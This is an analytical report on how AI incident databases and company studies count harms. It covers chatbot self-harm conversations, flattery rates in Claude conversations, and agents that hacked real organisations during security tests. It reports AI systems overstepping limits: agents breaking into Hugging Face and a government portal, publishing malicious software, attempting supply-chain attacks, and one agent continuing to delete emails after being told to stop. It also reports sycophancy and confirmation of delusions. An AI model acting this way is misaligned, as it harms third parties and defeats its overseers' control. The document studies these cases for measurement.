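The AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, and only some search for cases. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1828.

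The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates the process for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its software collects clusters of news articles about the same event, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may produce two entries. The total number of entries isn't stable. It was about 17,600 in mid-September 2026 and dropped to about 17,000 within days.

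Many of these entries describe no failure. In one week of September 2026, the monitor's hazard entries included a speech by China's security minister, a United Nations appeal for regulation and a television interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic. It also created two entries for the same call by AI executives to slow development. Part of the total therefore measures how much people talk about the dangers of AI.

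The third collection, a tracker run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, type and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents and warns of sampling bias, because people submit the reports voluntarily. Since the tracker and the database share the same incidents, a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

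The most quoted yearly figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which takes them from the AI Incident Database. The Index gave 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, and 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55%, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy. The news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025 from the same database, according to TechRound.

Counts like these can differ because the totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. The database's editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes a list of new entries every three months. His list for May to July 2026, in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), has 148 entries. Of the first 122, about two thirds describe events from before May, including 37 from 2025. Those 37 equal a tenth of the Index's total for 2025.

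### A count has five factors

The number of entries about a given kind of failure is

entries = uses × failures per use × chance of detection × chance of publicity × chance of admission

A failure passes detection if somebody notices it and recognises that an AI system was involved. It passes publicity if a journalist, court or company makes it known, and admission if a collection picks up the report and accepts it. Each chance applies only to failures that got through the step before. (Mengesha and colleagues divide the same path into six stages.)

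Suppose that in one year, use of an AI system grows by 50%, its failure rate halves, and journalists become three times as likely to report a failure.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 15 million | × 1.5 |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × 0.5 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 750 | × 0.75 |
| Chance of detection | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
| Chance of publicity | 4% | 12% | × 3 |
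| Chance of admission | 40% | 40% | × 1 |
| Entries | 8 | 18 | × 2.25 |

The number of recorded failures has more than doubled, even though the system fails half as often per use and the total number of failures has fallen by a quarter.

The same arithmetic applies to the 55% rise in 2025, which could have happened whether failures per use rose or fell. Assuming the three chances stayed the same, failures per use fell by about half if use of AI tripled that year, and rose by about 29% if use grew by only a fifth.

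The three chances also vary with the severity of the failure. If there are 1,000 minor failures, each with a 0.1% chance of being recorded, and ten severe ones, each with a 50% chance, the record will contain about one minor failure and five severe ones. If developers then prevent half of the minor failures, total failures fall by almost half, but the expected number of entries drops only from 6 to 5.5.

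### What the studies of these collections found

Some harms are rarely detected. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The chatbot's reply will almost certainly get an entry. But no single applicant can see the pattern in the credit scores, and the lender may replace the model before anyone describes it.

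Publicity depends on what interests journalists at the time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), by three business students at George Washington University, used software to group the AI Incident Database's reports from 1996 to 2024 by similarity of meaning. Reports of robot accidents were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded. Coverage of biased algorithms grew as companies and governments adopted them, and reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023.

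The database published this work on its blog, but nobody has peer-reviewed it, and the method can't separate a change in journalists' interest from a change in the technology people used. Most usefully, the students attribute a dip in the reports the database took in during 2022 to limits in data collection, not to a decline in incidents. A trend line starting in 2022 would therefore overstate the growth that followed.

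*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports in the OECD's monitor into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, others take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. Because the shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even when its incidents increase. If privacy stories go from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 300, their share falls from 20% to 10%.

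The OECD also reports on its monitor that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. All AI news is the wrong denominator for measuring safety, because the share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits.

Once a report reaches an editor, admitting it to the record still takes judgement. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work on the database, reviews the more than 750 incidents in it for cases that strained their rules. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. The scandal has one entry, though the editors could have treated each family as a separate incident. It is also hard to assign to a year because nobody can say exactly when it began or ended.

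Paeth and colleagues found a similar problem with popular language models, where one flaw can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. The database therefore treats repeats of a known incident as variants of it. This keeps the collection manageable, but a tenfold increase in a familiar failure may add very little to the count, while a single new kind of failure adds a full entry.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that the database is a biased sample and ask what can still be learned from it. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, recording who built each system, who used it and who was harmed. They found that even the number of reports about an incident is a poor guide to its importance. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), had described incidents with more reports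 as typically more damaging or sensational. But in the 2025 paper, one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Richards and colleagues think the record is more useful for studying how people react to failures. Incidents with no known developer or operator, most of them deepfakes, make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the 48 incidents tagged as having drawn a response. The researchers suggest that when victims have nobody to hold responsible, parents, politicians and others step in.

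Selection could also produce some of that difference. A fatal car crash will probably make the news however people react to it. An anonymous deepfake at a school may make the news only because parents protested, so deepfakes that drew no reaction would be missing from the database. Comparing incidents within the database avoids claims about the world outside it, but the comparison is still biased if public reaction makes one kind of incident more likely to be recorded than it does another.

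### When the number of uses is roughly known

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use for one serious problem. They estimated the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States sought support. The table compares these estimates with the entries they found.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
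| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Distinct individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Entries grew far faster than the estimated harm, and the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The number of people harmed could still have risen, because many more people were using chatbots.

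The 12 entries from the AI Incident Database for 2025 comprise six individual cases, three safety tests and three articles about wider patterns. One of those articles was about OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harmful conversations behind the entries. The estimate was two for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025, and most of the increase came from two of the articles.

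The estimates in the lower half of the table are much less certain than they look. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to every major chatbot. They also assumed, based on OpenAI's test results, that 60% of responses were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

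Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful responses by multiplying conversations by OpenAI's failure rates. Dividing that number by conversations just returns an average of OpenAI's rates, so the fall in the harmful share is not an independent finding. OpenAI measured those rates on especially challenging conversations, so a rate of 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Allowing for rough errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while risk per use fell, 10% to both rising, and the rest to no clear answer.

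### How one famous case brings in others

A well-known case can raise several of the chances in the formula. People who had a similar experience now recognise it as an AI failure, journalists look for more examples, and editors search old news for cases they missed.

Doctors and patients report many suspected side effects voluntarily. After a warning or a news story links a drug to a side effect, they may report that side effect more often for that drug, even if it has become no more common. Drug-safety specialists call this notoriety bias.

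Notoriety bias can distort comparisons between drugs as well as total report counts. Safety reviewers often look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose liver damage accounts for 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug, or 2%, and 1% of reports about other drugs. If publicity doubles the liver reports for the first drug and changes nothing else, they become 40 of 1,020, or 3.9%. The drug's share of liver reports is now almost four times that of other drugs instead of twice, although no more patients have been harmed.

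The same process affects editors, as the latest entries in the AI Incident Database show. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local news and then worked back through earlier coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place.

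The same batch has five consecutive entries about people who allegedly used ChatGPT before or after acts of violence in Florida, Maine, Finland and Israel. The events happened between February 2025 and April 2026, but they entered the database together. Someone may have searched for similar cases after one became prominent, although the numbering alone can't prove it.

The search improves the record by recovering real events that the database had missed, but readers go wrong if they treat the date of entry as the date of harm. Incident dates offer a partial check, because a surge caused by searching will contain a larger share of old events than a surge in new failures. Atherton logged 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026. Many of the later entries describe older events, so much of that increase could come from extra searching.

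### Existence, frequency and cause

A recorded case can support three different claims, and selection affects each one differently.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, no matter how hard someone searched for it or why it became famous. Documentation matters because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and many of its titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". For a widely used system, though, one case is very little evidence of risk. If people use a system a billion times a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use will happen about once a day.

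To show how often a failure happens, a researcher needs to know how many uses the failures came from and have some idea of how many failures went unrecorded. Without some idea of the unrecorded failures, verified cases give only a minimum rate. If all six individual self-harm cases from 2025 in the AI Incident Database are genuine, then at least one in two million of the relevant conversations went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues estimate one in three, so the minimum is correct but far too low to be useful.

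To show that an AI system caused a harm, investigators have to establish that the harm would not have occurred without it. Paeth and colleagues call this claim "inherently counterfactual" and say it may be impossible to know whether it is true. Even when the system clearly caused the harm, investigators need further evidence to show why it behaved that way. Possible reasons include a misleading instruction, a software fault or a goal that its developers didn't intend.

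Publicity can help establish what caused a failure, because it attracts investigators. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae used reports from official investigations to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as technical faults. Few entries in the database have that much evidence. A finding about one crash also can't show that most crashes have the same causes, because that would require a representative sample.

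### How much of the record concerns a system's own conduct?

Misalignment probably accounts for a small part of the record. Published classifications give a rough idea of its share, but they don't clearly separate it from misuse and plain error.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. In such cases, the system usually did what a person asked. The other half includes car crashes, false legal citations and faulty facial recognition, most of which seem to result from error.

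According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents classed as intentional has risen every year since 2021, and so has the share attributed to humans instead of AI systems. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Systems may be making fewer mistakes, but a large increase in deepfake incidents would also lower that share, even if the number of mistakes kept growing.

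These figures depend on a language model's reading of news reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check in which two experts and eight models classified ten incidents. The experts' agreement on how severe the harm was reached only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did well on cause, including whether somebody acted intentionally. They did badly on the regulatory risk category, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the best model matched the experts. The researchers used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to test them, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590 or so. They plan a larger study.

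Atherton's themes for the 148 entries from May to July 2026 provide a second, independent breakdown. Scams, political manipulation, sexual images and other misuse of people's likenesses or identities make up 76 entries (51%). The themes most likely to include misalignment are chatbots involved in self-harm, violence or other personal risks (11 entries) and AI agents and cybersecurity (11 entries), which together make up 15%.

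Of the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity that make up that 15%, at least five describe people who used an AI system for an attack or tried to trick one. Another describes an agent that reportedly kept trying to delete a researcher's emails after she told it to stop. Atherton adds that several notable agent incidents from late July arrived too late for this batch, so the share could be higher in the next one.

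## What do publicised chatbot failures show about misalignment?

Chatbot failures are only a small part of the incident record, but they include some of the best-known cases of AI systems behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. Those cases show that such failures happen but not how often, because people choose which transcripts to post and many harms never come to light. In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, severe problems were rare, and milder ones such as flattery were more than 20 times as common. Even that sample can't show how many people would have been harmed without a chatbot.

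### Transcripts that people chose to post

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, soon known to users by an internal code name, Sydney. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that it had sent one user a reply about feeling "betrayed and angry" after the user identified as a journalist. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes a chat in which the chatbot called a user "unreasonable and stubborn" for correcting it. Users gathered more examples on a Reddit forum, but they had little reason to post ordinary answers, such as one about train times.

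Suppose each message to a chatbot has a fixed chance of producing an alarming reply, and users send it a million messages.

| Chance per try | Expected alarming replies in a million tries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost exactly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | 5% |

If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the reply never appears in a million conversations is 0.9999^1,000,000, or less than 1 in 10^43. A single genuine transcript makes a rate of 1 in 20 million unlikely, but it fits 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally well, so the public would still see the reply if a developer made it ten times rarer.

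Users who want an alarming reply can also make one more likely. Suppose 1% of the million tries are deliberate provocations, which get the alarming reply 1 time in 100, while other messages get it 1 time in 10,000. The provocations then produce 100 alarming replies, and the other messages produce 99. If the people provoking the chatbot post half of their alarming replies and other users post 1 in 100 of theirs, the public will see about 51 transcripts, 50 of them from provocations, and none of the failed attempts.

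Microsoft's explanation of its Bing chatbot's failures fits this pattern. The company said they occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions, when users could provoke replies outside the intended tone, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* reports that one famous session, with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, lasted two hours. Microsoft soon limited chats to six turns, which it claimed would cover natural daily use for the "vast majority" of people, My TechDecisions reported.

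The famous transcripts probably came from unusual use, but they revealed a real fault. They are weaker evidence about its cause. Microsoft said the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions, which could produce hostile words without any hostile aim.

Publicity for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 depended less on users choosing what to share, because Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the posts to an update that brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours.

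xAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025), describes something close to an attribution study. The company ran experiments to find which instructions caused the behaviour, and blamed three passages, including one that told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". But xAI named the passages without publishing how often Grok misbehaved with and without each one, so outsiders can't calculate a risk ratio (RR).

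Musk first said that Grok had made the offensive posts because it was too compliant with users' prompts. Maginative reported that on 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through instructions, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, adds that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI didn't intend the posts, but its instructions had encouraged something like them, so Grok is a poor example of a system pursuing its own goals.

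A planned test avoids much of this selection, because the testers can count successes as well as failures. In October 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for under-18s. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the testers used more than a dozen accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and none produced a timely alert to parents. If each account had an independent 50% chance of producing a timely alert, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be 1 in 4,096.

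OpenAI replied that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours, and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The strength of the result depends on how many accounts had been, and even then a missing alert may be an ordinary software fault. The test also found that the chatbot didn't reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help. This finding is more relevant to misalignment because it concerns the chatbot's own replies.

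### Deaths and delusions

Long, personal conversations, which were unusual on Bing, are central to several lawsuits over users' deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide the following year. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes a reply in which the chatbot claimed it had seen his "darkest thoughts" and was still his friend. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties sued that November.

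By October 2026 families and others had filed at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model OpenAI has since retired, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of these cases also involved other AI models. These links don't establish that a chatbot caused the deaths.

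Other cases concern delusions. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) mentions a father of three who became convinced he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security.

There may be far more cases than we know about. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. She had told ChatGPT how bad things were, but not her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Her parents found out months later, when the friend asked to see her laptop and discovered nearly 1,800 pages of conversation. If the friend hadn't asked, Rottenberg's death might never have been connected with a chatbot.

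Dividing 13 lawsuits by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users gives about one lawsuit per 69 million users. This ratio isn't an estimate of risk, because it leaves out undiscovered cases and includes claims that a court may reject.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Counting signs of distress across all users gives much better data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show such signs in a given week. The table applies its percentages to the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then, and to the 900 million reported in 2026.

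| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, of 800 million | People, of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of messages also uses a broader definition than the share of users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

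The last column assumes that the October 2025 rates still held a year later. Hawaii Public Radio was still using the 0.15% figure in August 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, gave figures on time spent and breaks taken, but these don't measure harm. On average, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping.

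Detecting rare signs of distress is difficult even with an accurate classifier. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and the software correctly flags 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of the other users, that adds about 70 more people. The company would report a rate of 0.15% when the true rate was 0.10%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

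A suicidal person can get a good reply from a chatbot, so even a perfect count of distressed users would not give the number of failures. A researcher would also need to know what share of those users got a bad reply. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show suicidal signs each week got one, the failures affected 12,000 people a week, and if 0.1% did, they affected 1,200. OpenAI said that an update had cut unwanted replies in these conversations by about 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after.

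In tests published by OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The rate rose from 27% to 92% for conversations involving psychosis, mania or similar problems, and from 50% to 97% for those involving emotional reliance.

OpenAI built its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which inflates these failure rates and may also have exaggerated the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 10% of all conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good.

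Some of OpenAI's gains are surely real, because psychiatrists and psychologists who compared replies found 39% to 52% fewer unwanted ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so any failure rate depends partly on who is judging.

### A random sample of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for problems in Claude's effect on users as well as for signs of distress. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model rated these for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements, or take over their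 personal decisions.

For beliefs, a "mild" rating meant flattery or a minor error that Claude failed to correct. A "severe" rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. The approximate rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Risk to the user's | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
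| Moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

With so many conversations, chance alone would shift the rate of 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) by only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Rating errors matter more. When the researchers checked the larger model against 350 human ratings of 50 conversations, it gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

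Errors of a single level can greatly change the severe rate because moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate belief cases as severe, those errors would account for more than half of the severe cases it reported. Other errors lower the count. In a separate check, the small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

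The rates also depend on what else people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involve software development, which very rarely raises these risks. If it never raised them, the rate of severe belief cases in the other conversations would be about 0.13%. More coding conversations would lower the overall rate without making anyone safer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

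These figures are per conversation, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figures. Someone who has ten conversations a week, each with a 1 in 1,300 chance of a severe problem, has about a 1 in 130 chance of at least one that week. In reality, severe cases are probably spread less evenly, with many of them among a few heavy users.

To illustrate the scale, Sharma and colleagues assumed a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for Claude, about 76,000 of those would carry a severe risk to the user's beliefs. This calculation applies Claude's rate to another company's chatbot and users, although the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

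Most of their figures measure the risk of harm rather than confirmed harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message drafted by Claude and regretting it. Both numbers may be too low, because people who regret an action may never tell the chatbot, or too high, because the researchers had only a handful of examples to check these ratings against.

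### What would have happened without the chatbot?

Neither company's data include a counterfactual probability (p0), which here is the chance of the same harm without the chatbot. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family was partly a claim about p0, since it said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. But a chatbot can raise the risk of harm even when p0 is high. If it raised a person's risk from 10% to 20%, the risk ratio (RR) would be 2.

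Suppose that 9 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide each year without it, which is roughly the worldwide rate and comes to 81,000 deaths. Many of those people would have talked to the chatbot in their last weeks, even if it had no effect on them. A risk ratio of 1.01 would mean 810 extra deaths a year, and 0.99 would mean 810 fewer. We can't tell from a list of 13 lawsuits whether the chatbot raises or lowers the number of deaths.

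News reports leave out the people a chatbot helps, just as they leave out the snowmelt floods that no longer happen in England, because there is no event to report. If a reply persuades someone to call a friend, nobody reports it. Many people could benefit. In a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, cited by Mills Rodrigo, 13% had asked an AI system for mental health advice. In the United States, about 40% of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in 2023 got no treatment, so for some users the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

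Simply comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether chatbots help or harm people, because people may turn to them when they are already struggling. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random. Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues ran such trials of sustained AI use in 2025, and according to Sharma and colleagues, neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. This counts against assuming that unreported benefits must outweigh the reported harms.

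An average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, so it doesn't show that chatbots are safe for the most vulnerable users. Detecting changes in very rare outcomes also requires very large trials. If a chatbot doubled the yearly risk of some harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

For misalignment, it may be more useful to ask how the same conversations would have gone with a better-behaved chatbot than to imagine a world without chatbots. OpenAI's 65% cut in unwanted replies is a comparison of this kind. With the updated model as the counterfactual, the older one was about 2.9 times as likely to give an unwanted reply, and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) was 0.65. This is the company's own estimate and concerns replies, not deaths, but it separates the model's behaviour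 from the user's distress.

### Failures that users like

News reports exaggerate how often chatbots produce dramatic replies and miss common failures that users enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. People who seemed to regret acting on Claude's output gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted a false belief remained pleased, so they had no reason to report it.

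Mild failures may do more harm in total than severe ones. The sample had about 22 mild belief cases for every severe one, so the mild cases would do more harm overall if each did even a twentieth as much harm as a severe one. Nobody has measured how much harm either kind does.

The trend is also unclear. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users chose to rate, but that could be because users had fewer plain mistakes to complain about. Anthropic says flattery has declined over successive Claude models.

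Sharma and colleagues also tested one possible cause. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The team collected 360 invented prompts that tended to draw out risky replies, and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then had a standard preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of risky replies among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, though it should have fallen if the model penalised them.

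The researchers picked these prompts because they caused trouble, so the experiment can't show how often Claude gives risky replies in ordinary use. The comparison is still fair, because the preference model chose among replies to the same prompts each time. The software that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the result is tentative. But it is better evidence of misalignment than an alarming transcript, because it suggests that a standard training method does little to discourage behaviour the developer doesn't want.

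## What do publicised agent incidents show about misalignment?

An AI agent runs programs and uses websites over many steps, so it can do harm through its actions, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm through what it writes. Between July and September 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real companies or people during security tests. These cases show that capable models sometimes take serious unauthorised actions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Some of the cases came to light close together only because people had begun to search old records.

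### How the cases became public

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agents, which had been taking an internal test of hacking skills, were its own. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

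On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In the most serious one, Claude published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

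The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its case through a security alert. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the test responsible within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that had spent several days acting against real people and organisations. The most serious attempt was a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that others rely on. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published the case on 4 August, the same day another outside tester reported similar ones, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

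| Case | When it happened | What revealed it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the break-in | July |
| First three Anthropic incidents | Before 30 July | Search of old transcripts | 30 July |
| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | Security alert | 4 August |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | Review of files for METR in August | September |

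Other cases became public through the press or a government. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters article of 5 August, which relayed The Information's report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

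The publication dates of the cases in the table suggest a sudden increase, but the events go back at least to January. Anthropic's four incidents were found by searching old files, so they would have surfaced in whatever month somebody looked. The other two cases weren't found by searching, because a victim noticed one and a routine alert revealed the other. They were also separate events, according to OpenAI's updated account, which Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Two serious events at two organisations in one month are worrying but too few to establish a trend.

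The searches have since grown. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four. This makes it less likely that many break-ins at Anthropic remain undiscovered. It gives no information about developers that haven't searched, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

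Anthropic's two searches also show how much a rate depends on the denominator. The first three incidents together involved six test runs, or about one for every 23,500 transcripts in the first search. All four incidents together involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts in the second. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 mainly because the wider search included other kinds of work, such as training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude faced a hard hacking task and had internet access by mistake.

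### Shared causes

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Because the four incidents share one underlying fault, they are weak evidence of how often such faults occur, but better evidence of what models do when one occurs.

Setup errors that harm nobody get much less attention. In a later AISI test, a mistake gave two OpenAI models more access to a simulated company network than the researchers had intended. Internet access was off, so no outsider was at risk. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is mostly about how well the models performed and mentions the error only as a side detail.

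In the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the testers had also weakened or switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, so that they could measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its first three incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products, but their assessments give a reason to expect fewer such incidents in ordinary use.

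### Nineteen actions, ten runs or one incident

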